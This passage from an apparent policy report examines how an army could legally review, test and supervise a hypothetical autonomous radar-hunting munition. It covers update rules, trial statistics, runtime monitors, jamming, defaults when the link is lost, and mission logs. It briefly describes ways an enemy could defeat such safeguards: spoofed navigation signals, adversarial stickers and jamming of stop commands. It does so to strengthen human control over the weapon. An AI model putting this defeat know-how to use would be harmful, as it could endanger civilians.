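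The simplest option is to freeze the software, so that the army reviews one version, records its digital fingerprint and allows only that version on the munition. But an enemy could make a frozen version useless by changing the paint or shape of its radar vehicles, and known errors would remain uncorrected. Directive 3000.09 requires testers to show that a weapon can be reprogrammed quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. If legal review of every correction took months, a faulty weapon would stay in service longer, unless the army withdrew it in the meantime.

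A weapon that keeps learning after activation is harder to review, because its behaviour can change between the review and the strike without anyone sending an update. Reviewers could approve it only if they could set boundaries that the learning cannot cross and confirm that those boundaries hold. Confirming this is very difficult with present machine-learning systems. Retraining between missions is easier to review, since the army can test the new version before loading it.

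The American directive requires a new senior review when a weapon has been modified so much that the original approval no longer covers it. It lists changes in algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets and expected enemy countermeasures. The table applies this list to the radar-hunting munition.

| Change | New senior review under the 2023 directive? | Sensible legal response |
|---|---|---|
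| A clearer map display | Unlikely | Tell the lawyers, who need not act |
| Retraining on new pictures of the same radars | Only if the algorithm differs substantially | Review again if errors exceed an approved ceiling |
| A new type of vehicle in the target profile | Likely | Review before use |
| Use in a port instead of open country | Likely | Review before use |
| Enemy decoys that look like radars | Likely, if the army modifies the munition in response | Suspend or restrict use, then review |
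| One operator supervising four munitions instead of one | Not on the list | Review before use |

The last row shows a gap. If an army quadruples an operator's workload, a real veto can become nominal even though the code hasn't changed. The directive requires commanders to use a weapon consistently with its training, procedures and approval, so they should not make such a change casually. But it would be safer to list changes in staffing, warning time and the power to intervene alongside changes in algorithms.

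Small updates that don't look alarming individually can also add up. Suppose the munition wrongly accepts one lookalike in 1,000, and each of ten updates raises that rate by 10 per cent. After all ten, the rate is about 2.6 in 1,000, and the expected number of wrongful acceptances in a 40-square-kilometre search rises from 0.02 to about 0.05. Reviewers should therefore compare each version with the one they last approved, not just with the version before it. The American directive uses the approved weapon as its baseline.

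A workable rule could require lawyers to review an update before installation if it widens the permitted targets, places or times, or leaves people with less chance to intervene. If an update only removes a vehicle type from the target profile or shortens the search, the army could install it at once and have lawyers check it afterwards. Retraining often improves performance on some objects and worsens it on others, so testers would have to measure its effect before anyone could classify the update.

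### Putting the human role into the contract

If lawyers require a 30-second warning, someone has to tell the manufacturer to build it. Goussac and Boulanin divide military purchasing into six phases: assessing the need, specifying the technical requirements, looking for suppliers, choosing one, managing the contract and reviewing the result. They consider the specification and the contract especially important. At the specification stage, officials can turn a general principle into a requirement that a supplier can price and a tester can check. Adding the requirement later may mean redesigning the munition.

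The contract then sets out what the supplier must deliver and prove. For the radar-hunting munition, the army could refuse delivery unless the alert and the stop command pass trials run by the army. It could also require the supplier to hand over the results of failed tests as well as successful ones, keep the logs in a format that army investigators can read, and give notice of every update. Goussac and Boulanin recommend using contracts to secure the documents that legal reviewers need and to provide for repeated assessment as the software changes.

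They also want states to ask whether they need AI for the task at all, to remain able to test suppliers' claims independently, and to make clear who is responsible for each purchasing decision. The British ministry's AI Model Arena, a pilot launched in November 2025, is a step towards independent testing because it assesses different companies' models against the ministry's own benchmarks. A good score would not show whether an operator can supervise a weapon that uses the model.

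Fast procurement makes legal review harder. The Pentagon's 2023 Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Officials said it would follow existing policy, but Goussac and Boulanin found it unclear how the department could apply its guidance in so little time. Britain's 2024 purchasing model allows up to five years for equipment and three for digital programmes, and it favours delivering a minimum version first and improving it later. That can work for an autonomous weapon if the contract requires the minimum version to include the stop command and the operator's display, so that the first crews have them.

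Under an arrangement sometimes called "AI as a service", the supplier keeps updating the product after delivery. The June memorandum requires American agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This should help reviewers, because they can naturally be consulted when each update comes up for approval. The policy also bars companies from being able to disable a system that the forces depend on, which leaves a supplier such as Anthropic with few ways to enforce its own conditions about human control.

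The SIPRI proposals are sensible but largely untested, and nobody has shown that better contracts lead to better supervision in combat. Goussac and Boulanin relied on public documents, interviews and a closed workshop, and chose their three countries as illustrations. They found it difficult to establish how states apply their commitments when they buy AI.

### Reviewing one's own weapons in secret

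Legal review is open to the criticism that the state judges its own weapons. The lawyers usually work for the ministry that wants the weapon, often after it has already spent a great deal of money, and outsiders rarely learn what they advised. In the United States, the working group that supports the senior review consists entirely of federal employees and serving members of the armed forces. If a lawyer objected to the radar-hunting munition and a senior official overruled the objection, the public would probably never find out.

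Some secrecy is justified. An enemy who knew the munition's confidence threshold, or which visual features it uses to identify targets, could build better decoys or hide its own radars. The lawyers may also give franker advice if they do not expect it to be published. But these reasons do not justify keeping the whole file secret. In 1997 *The Army Lawyer*, a US Army journal, printed the legal review of a combat shotgun. A shotgun involves fewer secrets than a targeting algorithm, but the example shows that a government can publish its legal reasoning about a weapon.

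Many states prefer to share good practice, and specialists have met to discuss reviewing autonomous weapons and set up an online portal about national procedures. Goussac and Boulanin add that states should publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates and testing protocols. Shared methods would help most where a government has no review procedure or lacks people who understand machine learning. They do much less about a ministry that knows how to do a proper review but does not want an unwelcome answer, though that problem is probably less common. Whether exchanges between governments could expose such a ministry is a question about verification between states.

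Within a country, a parliamentary committee or auditor with security clearance could read the whole file, including any waiver and any advice that officials rejected. The public could receive a short summary. For this munition, the summary might be that the army may use it only against military radar vehicles, in thinly populated areas and under live supervision, and that any change to the target profile needs a new review. An enemy would learn from the summary that the munition is not meant for cities, which is a real disadvantage. But journalists and other governments could use it to recognise a breach if the army used the munition over a port.

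## What testing can and cannot prove

Suppose lawyers approve the radar-hunting munition on condition that it stays inside its search area, rarely mistakes a crane for a radar, and gives its operator a real chance to stop a wrongful strike. Engineers can prove mathematically that the software respects the boundary, as long as the munition's position data is accurate. Testers can only estimate, from a sample of trials, how often it will mistake a crane for a radar. The operator's chance of stopping a strike depends on how the operator and the munition work together, so testing them separately can give a badly wrong answer.

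| Property | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Area boundary, time limit, engagement cap, response to a lost link | Proof of the control software, and a monitor that enforces the limits in flight | False position data; events the engineers left out |
| Lookalikes wrongly accepted, radars missed | Error rates from many varied trials | War may differ from the trials |
| Operator's predictions and power to stop a strike | Trials of trained crews with the real software | Crew and machine may make the same mistakes |

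### Limits that software can enforce

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a design meets a written specification. In one common method, model checking, engineers describe the munition as a set of states (searching, tracking, diving, diverting) with rules for moving between them. A program works through every sequence the rules allow, looking for one that breaks a requirement, such as "never start a dive after the search time has expired". If it finds one, the engineers can see how the failure happens. If it covers every sequence and finds none, the requirement holds for the model.

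Model checking can find faults in the engagement cap that ordinary tests miss. Suppose a launcher may fire two munitions per authorisation, but it loses power after the first launch and its count resets when it restarts. Ordinary tests might never include a power cut at that moment. A model checker would find the fault, but only if the engineers had included power cuts in the model.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that formal verification needs expensive expertise, becomes hard to compute for large systems and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world. Target recognition is hard to verify this way because nobody can specify, pixel by pixel, what makes a vehicle a radar. Engineers can prove narrower claims, such as that slightly brightening a particular picture won't change the software's answer,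 but that proof doesn't cover a picture of a different vehicle.

A runtime monitor avoids part of this problem. It is a small, separate program that checks the munition's position, clock and radio link many times a second and takes over if the munition is about to break a limit. The guidebook calls it a deterministic "wrapper" with authority to bring the system to a fail-safe condition. Engineers then need to prove only that the monitor works and that the other software can't bypass it, however complicated the recognition software is.

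The monitor has to intervene before the munition reaches the boundary. Suppose the munition flies at 50 metres per second, its estimated position may be off by 30 metres, the monitor takes a second to react, and the turn carries the munition another 200 metres. The monitor must then intervene 280 metres before the boundary, which leaves about 34 square kilometres to search in a circular area of 40. The boundary must also apply to the point of impact, since a munition just inside the line could dive at something just outside it.

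The monitor can enforce the boundary correctly only if it has the munition's true position. If an enemy transmits false satellite-navigation signals that shift the munition's apparent position by five kilometres, the monitor will enforce the boundary in the wrong place, even though the proof is still valid. Designers can make the munition check its satellite position against its motion sensors and the landmarks its camera detects, and ditch if they don't match. The time limit is more robust because it needs only an onboard clock.

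The emergency action needs checking too. The guidebook describes a safety analysis of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. Experts did the analysis after the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes but before the flight test, and found 50 more safety-critical issues. These included unclear handovers between the software and people, and a "safety" manoeuvre for handing over control that might itself have been unsafe. The team made 49 changes to the test procedures as a result.

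### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the munition wrongly accepts each lookalike with an unknown probability *p*, and the trials are independent, so that an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely. The probability of getting through *n* trials without an error is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

Testers want the largest error rate that could still plausibly produce a clean result. By convention, they usually draw the line where a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

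(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Here *p* is the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate, so a bound of 0.001 requires about 3,000 trials without an error.

If the munition makes one error, testers have to add the probability of exactly one error to the probability of none:

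(1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 4.74/*n*

They then need about 4,740 trials to support the same claim.

| Claim, at 95 per cent confidence | Trials with no failure | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate below 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Error rate below 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,740 | About 6,300 |
| Operators stop at least 95 per cent of wrongful engagements | 59 | 93 | 124 |

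The 95 per cent is the test's chance of rejecting a munition that errs on average once in 1,000 lookalikes, so such a munition has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If its manufacturer ran the test 14 times and reported only the best result, the munition would have about an even chance of passing, unless the contract required the manufacturer to hand over the failed results.

The test can also fail weapons that meet the requirement. A munition that errs once in 2,000 lookalikes makes half as many errors as the requirement allows, but has only about a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without one. Even a munition that errs once in 10,000 would fail about a quarter of the time. Testers can make the test fairer by running more trials and allowing a few errors. They also need to set a minimum share of real radars for the munition to find, because a munition that never attacks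 would make no errors with lookalikes.

Testers need different cranes, in different weather and from different angles, because 3,000 pictures of the same crane are not 3,000 independent trials. Even then, an average error rate can hide a weakness. If testers use 300 examples of each of ten kinds of lookalike, a munition that wrongly accepts three cranes in 1,000 but makes no other errors has about a 41 per cent chance of passing without an error. Near a port where every lookalike is a crane, its error rate would be three times the limit.

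### Testing the operator with the machine

The figure of 59 for operators comes from the same formula. If operators stop exactly 95 per cent of wrongful engagements, their chance of stopping 59 in a row is 0.95^59, or just under 5 per cent.

Wrong targets have to be as rare in the test as they are in service, because operators who see more of them will start to expect them. If one alert in 100 is wrong, a crew must handle about 5,900 alerts to encounter 59 wrong ones, which takes roughly 490 hours at one alert every five minutes. The operators also need to be a fair sample of those who will use the weapon, since 59 successes by one excellent sergeant are weak evidence of how others would perform.

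It is tempting to test the machine and the operator separately and multiply their error rates. If the machine wrongly accepts one lookalike in 1,000 and operators miss 5 per cent of wrong targets, the product is one wrongful strike per 20,000 lookalikes. But the correct calculation is:

P(wrongful strike) = P(machine accepts the lookalike) × P(operator misses the error, given that the machine made it)

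The operator and the software may make the same mistakes if they rely on the same camera image, so the second probability can be much higher than 5 per cent. The invented figures below cover 100,000 lookalikes, 10,000 of which are blurred by haze in the camera image.

| Image | Lookalikes | Machine wrongly accepts | Operator's miss rate | Wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90,000 | 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
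| Poor | 10,000 | 90 | 41% | 36.9 |
| All | 100,000 | 100 | 5% on average across all images | 37 |

Multiplying the averages predicts five wrongful strikes, but the true figure is 37. Both averages are accurate, but multiplying them gives the wrong number because most of the machine's errors come from images that operators also find difficult.

Testers should therefore show operators mistakes that the software really makes. If they invent mistakes that are easier to catch, the operators' results will look too good. At one error per 1,000 lookalikes, testers would need about 59,000 lookalikes to collect 59 real mistakes, which is feasible with recorded images but not with live flights.

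American test policy recognises that the operator and the machine need testing together. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) tells testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions it was designed for, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. The department's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) treats testing of human-machine teams as critical to avoiding costly rework. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, adds that technical scores for a system or its parts may not correlate directly with how it performs in operations. But the guidebook on autonomous systems says the Pentagon's models and measures for such teams "are not yet comprehensive or mature", so testers have no settled way to measure the teamwork they are told to evaluate.

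### Why results may not carry over to war

The formulas assume that targets and surroundings in war resemble those in the trials. Engineers call a difference between the two "distribution shift", and it can reduce accuracy even when the new pictures look ordinary to people. In 2019 the computer scientist Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original method as closely as they could. Image-recognition programs scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs.

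In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program trained to find a missile in images taken at an oblique angle. Given images from a sensor that looked almost straight down, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported about 90 per cent confidence, according to the news site Defense One. Recognition software has improved greatly since then, so these figures are a poor guide to current systems, but they show why a confidence threshold that works on a test range may not filter out errors elsewhere.

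An enemy can also create a shift on purpose. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and made a classifier misread it in about 85 per cent of video frames filmed from a moving car. An average error rate means little against deliberate deception, because an enemy that finds a working disguise will put it on every radar. If the disguise makes a radar look like a civilian lorry, the army may respond by broadening the target profile, which puts real lorries at risk.

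Adversarial testing has people or software search for such weaknesses before the enemy does. The guidebook warns that the assumptions this testing makes about the adversary may be wrong, and that test ranges may lack the equipment to make it realistic. The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, reports in *Test and Evaluation Resources* that ranges need more realistic copies of enemy vehicles, with the camouflage and decoys that enemies use. It also finds that rival powers are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can develop validated, high-fidelity models of them.

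Testing can miss rare events even when there is no enemy. If a dangerous combination of circumstances occurs once in 10,000 missions, there is about a 74 per cent chance that it will not occur in 3,000 realistic trials. Testers can stage it, but only if someone has thought of it. Partly for this reason, the guidebook calls for testing to continue after armed forces have accepted a system.

Simulation makes large numbers of trials affordable, but its results depend on how well it imitates the real sensor and surroundings. Suppose a munition makes no errors in 30,000 simulated trials and 100 live ones. The simulated trials suggest an error rate below 1 in 10,000, but the live trials alone support only the claim that the rate is below about 3 in 100. Any stronger claim relies on the simulator, and a flaw in the simulator could affect every simulated trial in the same way.

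Delegations in Geneva disagreed about simulations as well as test conditions. According to the United Nations transcript, Ukraine wanted simulations to reproduce the actual circumstances of use, while the United Kingdom wanted to require simulations only "when necessary". Utrecht University's delegation proposed testing in "representative and anticipated" environments. "Representative" is the more useful word to a statistician because it means the mix of conditions in the test should match the mix in service. An army can match them only if it says in advance where it intends to fight.

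A software update can also invalidate test results. The manual says that training on the same data can produce different models on different runs, so a munition retrained on the same pictures still needs another test. If an update arrived every fortnight and each one needed 3,000 new live trials, testers would have to run more than 200 a day. In practice, they would rerun recorded images and reserve live flights for larger changes. But if developers see which images the software failed on, they can tune the next version to pass the same test. The manual therefore requires testers to withhold an independent set of data from developers, including examples unlike those in training. It also requires plans to specify what will trigger retesting after fielding. It does not yet apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, because test procedures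 for them are not mature.

### The Pentagon's test office

Someone outside the programme has to check whether its trials were realistic. In the United States, the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) does this. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals that included malfunctioning M16 rifles in Vietnam, and it reports directly to the defense secretary and Congress.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon's weapons-testing office. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. Hegseth said the changes would remove "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" and save $300 million a year. Some posts were later restored, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the congressional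 watchdog, lists 45 authorised posts in January 2026. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of them.

GAO auditors found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Remaining staff took on more programmes, including some outside their expertise, and lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. They told the auditors that weapons with undocumented shortfalls were now more likely to reach troops. Their office had shrunk, which gave them a reason to say this, but the gaps were specific. One was in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming and false signals that can defeat a munition's boundary monitor.

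Some of these problems predate the cuts. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported four months before Hegseth's order that testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for AI. Fast-track purchasing creates another gap. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on one such route in February 2026, and that staff feared the armed services might use this route to avoid some tests. An autonomous munition bought this way might never be independently tested.

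Congress responded in the defence act for 2026 by requiring the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. In an August 2026 letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross argued that the Pentagon was not meeting this requirement and asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts. They also said the Pentagon had not yet addressed any of the 13 recommendations on test policy that GAO made in December 2025, such as involving testers earlier, although it had fully accepted seven and partly accepted five.

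On 30 July 2026 the office removed links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website. The Pentagon said this was to strengthen operational security. POGO, a group that campaigns for government accountability, found that the files were still on the site on 17 August and published its own links to them. All the reports were unclassified, so the security benefit is hard to see. They are one of the few independent sources for outsiders who want to know whether a weapon's operators could really control it.

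### What "adequately predictable and reliable" could mean

The July 2026 draft in Geneva required a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable". The ICRC considered this essential to meaningful human control. In the final week, Singapore noted that delegations such as the United Arab Emirates kept asking what standard the phrase set. Australia answered that a weapon should be predictable enough to inform human judgement and ensure that its effects are lawful. The adopted report omits the phrase, but a government that buys an autonomous weapon still has to decide when a test result is good enough.

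Reliability and predictability need separate pass marks. A munition that fails often, but always by ditching at a known point, is unreliable and fairly predictable. One that almost never fails, but does so without warning and in ways its crew can't explain, is reliable and still hard to control. For the radar-hunting munition, a pass mark could require all of the following:

- With 95 per cent confidence, the munition wrongly accepts fewer than 1 in 1,000 lookalikes of each listed type, and finds at least 80 per cent of real radars.
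- With the same confidence, operators stop at least 95 per cent of the software's own mistakes.
- Trained operators correctly predict what the munition will do in at least 90 per cent of unfamiliar scenes, including some in which it fails.
- The munition breaks no limit on area, time or engagements in any trial, including trials with jamming and false position signals.

Even this short list requires many trials: ten types of lookalike would need about 30,000 clean ones. The requirement for predictions also needs more evidence than the specification's test of 18 correct answers out of 20. On its own, that result shows with 95 per cent confidence only that an operator is right more than about 72 per cent of the time.

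The figures should depend on how much harm a government is willing to risk. With 20 lookalikes per search and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a campaign of 100 searches would produce about two wrongful acceptances. If operators stop 95 per cent of them, the expected number of wrongful strikes is 0.1 per campaign, or one in every ten campaigns. If operators miss 37 per cent, as in the example with hazy images, the expected number is 0.74. Statistics can't show whether either number is acceptable. The guidebook suggests using human performance as a baseline, but says suitable human standards may not exist. Such a baseline would at least show whether the munition does better than the soldiers it replaces.

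Under the manual, each programme sets the performance that a trained model must reach as part of its requirements process. This puts the choice close to people who want the weapon to pass. It would be better if the minister or senior commander who will answer for the weapon's use set the pass mark, with advice from lawyers and testers, and signed it before the trials begin. Under the guidebook, officials should document a risk tolerance before deployment, but by then they have seen the results and can choose a figure the weapon already meets.

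A treaty could leave the specification's figures to each state but require states to record their pass marks, confidence levels and test conditions in advance, and to let people outside the programme decide whether the weapon met them.

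## Keeping the conditions in force during operations

Lawyers and testers approve a weapon for use under certain conditions. For each mission, a commander has to decide whether those conditions exist, and someone has to stop the weapon if the conditions change. If a strike goes wrong, an investigator must be able to find out who made each decision and what the machine did.

### A convoy at a canal bridge

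*Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) describes 43 invented missions in which a commander might consider using an autonomous weapon. UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026) stresses that the compendium contains legal questions but no answers to them. The compendium is apparently the "field manual" that UNIDIR previewed to delegates in March 2026, at an event listed by UNODA (2026).

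In one scenario, the state of Alpha wants to destroy a night-time supply convoy belonging to its enemy, Beta. The convoy has two armoured vehicles, two military cargo trucks and an unknown number of commercial lorries. One of the lorries carries munitions or air-defence parts, but Alpha doesn't know which lorry it is. Civilians use the same road. Alpha plans to attack at a canal bridge, before the convoy reaches a more populated area. Cloud will soon make Alpha's sensors less reliable. Alpha's forces may attack only military objectives they have positively identified.

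The compendium doesn't specify a weapon, so suppose Alpha has a version of the radar-hunting munition that looks for Beta's armoured vehicles instead. Assume also that lawyers and testers have approved it on the same conditions, including 30 seconds' warning and a working stop command. The compendium suggests four roles for an autonomous weapon and asks whether the weapon would identify the convoy, the armoured vehicles or even the road as its target. The last column gives the answers that the rules on attacks seem to support.

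| Role | Difficulty | May the munition choose the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the escorts and military trucks | Military trucks can look like commercial ones | Escorts yes, within tight limits; trucks only if a person confirms each one |
| Attack the lorry with the special cargo | Nothing visible distinguishes it | No; people need better intelligence first |
| Suppress the escorts during a ground attack | Civilian cars may be close to them | Yes, within the same limits |
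| Watch the bridge and attack vehicles that try to bypass it | A civilian driver might also turn off to avoid trouble | It may watch, but a detour is not evidence of a military objective |

The unidentified lorry is the hardest case. It is a lawful target if it carries munitions, but attacking every lorry to be sure of hitting it would ignore the presumption that they are civilian. Disabling the leading escort might delay the convoy long enough for people to identify the right lorry. It would also trap civilian drivers in the queue, so Alpha could not then treat everything behind the escort as part of the convoy.

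Persi Paoli and colleagues also ask whether an autonomous weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as a non-autonomous one used for the same purpose. Alpha has an armoured battalion nearby. If its gunners, or the pilot of a remotely controlled drone, could see the vehicles more clearly and get the same result, the duty to choose means of attack that spare civilians would favour using them instead. Alpha's best argument for the autonomous munition is that Beta may jam the drone's radio link, but jamming would also block the munition's stop command.

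### What the commander must know and record

The compendium asks what a commander needs to know before deploying the weapon. For this mission, the commander should record at least the following before activation:

- which vehicles the munition may attack, why they are lawful targets, and when someone last confirmed that they were in the convoy
- how much civilian traffic there is, and the worst harm to civilians that any permitted strike could cause
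- how the munition performed in tests at night and under cloud
- who will supervise it, who can cancel the attack, and what the munition does if it loses its link
- why no other available weapon would achieve the same result with less danger to civilians
- when the authorisation ends, and which events end it sooner

This record would fit on a page, and in an emergency the commander could dictate it. Making it before the strike matters more than its length, because after a bad strike people tend to remember their reasons in light of the outcome. The record should also identify the specific images and reports the commander opened, since "intelligence reviewed" could describe a photograph from that evening or from the year before.

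### From approved limits to mission settings

The legal review might allow searches of up to 40 square kilometres for 30 minutes. For the convoy, the commander limits the search to two square kilometres around the bridge for 15 minutes and allows at most two strikes against armoured vehicles. Planners then enter these limits in the mission file. People may tighten the limits at each step, but to loosen them they must go back to whoever set them.

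Planning software can reject a search area that is too large, but it won't detect that someone has drawn an area of permitted size around the wrong bridge. A similar mistake killed three American soldiers and several Afghan allies in December 2001. An American air controller in Afghanistan changed the battery in a GPS receiver, which restarted showing its own position instead of the target's, and the controller passed on those coordinates for the bomb. Before launch, the munition should therefore transmit the settings it has loaded, so that a second person can compare them on a map with the commander's signed authorisation.

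After launch, the munition must keep to the conditions set for its use. During the final week in Geneva, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to retain the assurance that only a human can change a weapon's target and mission parameters. In the convoy example, the operator should be able to shrink the search area or end the search immediately, but should need the commander's approval to enlarge the area or prolong the search. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 similarly requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area to end it or get further input from an operator.

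### When the assessment lapses

Human Rights Watch (2025) argues that preset parameters become less effective the further ahead people set them, and that people should therefore exercise control at the time of attack. For the convoy, we can estimate from traffic how quickly the commander's assessment becomes unreliable.

Assume that the warhead endangers people within 100 metres of the impact and that civilian vehicles travel at 40 kilometres an hour. Each vehicle then spends about 18 seconds on the dangerous 200-metre stretch of road. If vehicles arrive at random, once a minute on average, the expected number on that stretch is 18/60, or 0.3, and the chance that at least one is there at any given moment is:

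1 − e^(−0.3) ≈ 26%

With one vehicle every ten minutes, the chance is about 3 per cent. The commander could reasonably judge a strike on the quieter road proportionate, but that judgment could be wrong half an hour later, when people start driving home from a village market.

The operator's live picture reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. If a stop command takes two seconds to arrive and the munition needs five to divert, the operator must decide at least seven seconds before impact. A car at 40 kilometres an hour covers 78 metres in that time, so the operator has to look for traffic up to 178 metres from the target. The specification's picture covers 200 metres around the target, which is just enough at that speed but too little for a car at 60 kilometres an hour.

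Some changes should end the authorisation before it expires. These include traffic above the level the commander assumed, cloud thicker than in the tests, and the convoy breaking up or unloading its cargo, which could remove the reason for the attack. In the compendium's adverse variant, electronic interference also produces duplicate tracks. Alpha might then send its second munition after an escort that doesn't exist, and the munition could attack the nearest match instead.

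If the front moves, the operator may be the last to know, because the munition's camera shows only the road. Alpha's own troops might cross the canal, or villagers might return after Beta's troops leave. Headquarters therefore needs someone who compares the battle map with every active search area and can cancel a mission. To resume a mission, the commander should make a new assessment from new information. Adding 15 minutes to the time limit would extend the permission without checking whether the reasons for it still hold.

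### Why jamming favours autonomy

A jammer drowns out the operator's commands with a stronger signal on the same frequencies. Radio power falls roughly with the square of distance, so a jammer near the target has a large advantage. If the operator is 10 kilometres from the munition and a jammer of equal power is 500 metres from it, the jamming signal reaches the munition (10,000/500)² = 400 times stronger than the operator's. Directional antennas and frequency changes can reduce this advantage, but the jamming gets stronger as the munition flies towards the jammer to attack.

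The same jammer may be too far from the operator to block the munition's video. The operator could then watch a bus drive onto the bridge and press "stop" without effect. Clear video is therefore poor evidence that the operator's veto still works. The munition should regularly acknowledge test commands, and treat the link as lost if those commands stop arriving, even while its video is still getting through.

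Both sides in the war in Ukraine have strong reasons to make drones less dependent on radio, but the best-documented use of autonomy there is for guidance. In a common arrangement, a pilot marks a vehicle on the video feed and software steers the drone towards it after jamming or terrain has cut the link. In a March 2025 report for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar wrote that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of attacks from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. A person chooses the target, so this is not autonomous selection, but nobody can call the drone off after the link fails.

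The evidence that weapons in Ukraine select their own targets is weaker. *New Scientist* reported in October 2023, based on the developer's account, that Ukrainian Saker Scout drones had done so on a small scale. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) stated that autonomous weapons are now being deployed in Ukraine. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, says that those used in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants in complex urban environments. These statements are plausible, but the word "autonomous" can cover both kinds of drone, and video of a drone hitting a lorry doesn't normally show whether a pilot or the software picked the target.

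Both armies also use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands without radio. The cable limits range and can snag or break, and it would suit a drone flying directly to the bridge better than a munition that circles. Even so, an army that says jamming makes human intervention impossible should have to explain why it couldn't use a cable, a relay aircraft or another weapon.

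### What the munition should do without a link

The default has to be in the mission settings before launch, because nobody can send instructions once the link is gone.

| Default | Advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Abort and ditch at a chosen point | No unsupervised strike | The enemy can stop any attack by jamming; people may be near the point |
| Return | The army keeps the munition and its data | An armed munition flies back over friendly troops, perhaps with false position data or too little fuel |
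| Finish an attack on a target a person has confirmed | Brief jamming does not waste the attack | Civilians may arrive after the confirmation |
| Continue searching within fixed limits | The mission survives jamming | Nobody can correct a wrong target or react to new facts |

What the munition should do after losing its link depends on why the lawyers approved the mission. If they counted on an operator's veto, losing the link removes a condition of approval, and the munition must not start an attack. If they approved a search of empty sea because no civilian object could match the target profile, they did not rely on a veto, so the munition could continue until its authorisation expires. The convoy mission is clearly an example of the first case, because there is civilian traffic on the bridge.

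The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive dealt with part of this problem by requiring designers to ensure that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms would not, after losing communications, select and engage targets that an operator had not already selected. That still allows a weapon to finish an attack on a chosen target. The risk depends on the delay and the traffic. In the ten seconds after the operator confirms an escort, the chance that another civilian vehicle enters the danger area is about 15 per cent if one vehicle arrives a minute on average, and under 2 per cent if one arrives every ten minutes. Letting the weapon continue for a short time without communications could be reasonable on the quiet road but not on the busy one.

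Aborting has a real military drawback, because a cheap jammer could save a convoy whose supplies will be used to kill Alpha's soldiers. Ordinary interference is much less of a problem. If the link drops for more than two seconds about once every ten minutes, the drops will spoil roughly one in twenty 30-second attack runs, and the munition can try again once it reconnects. Against continuous jamming, Alpha could first attack the jammer, which is easier to find than a silent lorry because it has to transmit.

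### What a mission log must contain

Persi Paoli and colleagues ask how an army would document a weapon's choice between targets so that the state can investigate alleged violations. A recording of the weapon's final dive would not be enough, because the decisive mistake might have happened at headquarters an hour earlier.

| Record | What an investigator can establish |
|---|---|
| The authorisation, and each image and report the commander opened | What information the commander had, and how old it was |
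| The mission file and the settings the munition sent back | Whether anyone entered a wrong or wider limit |
| Software version, target profile, later changes and who approved them | Whether the approved version flew, and who changed the mission |
| Objects the munition considered, with pictures, scores and rankings | Why it chose one vehicle over another |
| The operator's exact screen display, and every input | What the operator could have seen, and what they did |
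| When each command left the console, reached the munition and took effect; link quality in both directions | Whether a stop command was late, blocked or ignored |
| Position, speed and sensor faults | Whether the munition left its area or misread its surroundings |
| Pictures and casualty reports after the strike | What it hit, and the harm it did |

All the clocks must agree. If the console's clock is five seconds behind the munition's, the records could make it look as though an operator who pressed "stop" too late had pressed it in time, or as though the munition had failed to respond to the command.

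When jamming blocks its live video, the munition could preserve some evidence by repeatedly sending a short message before it dives. The message would contain its position, its settings and the score of its chosen target. A few hundred bytes are much easier to get through interference than video. If the second munition is nearby, it could record the strike.

Even a complete log can't show what the operator was thinking. It may show that a van was on the screen for 12 seconds, but not whether the operator missed it, took it for a military vehicle or decided it was too late to stop the strike. If the munition needs no approval, the log looks the same in all three cases, because the operator does nothing. An eye tracker could show that the operator looked at the van, but not that they understood what it was. Requiring operators to type a reason helps a little, but busy operators will soon start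 using a stock phrase.

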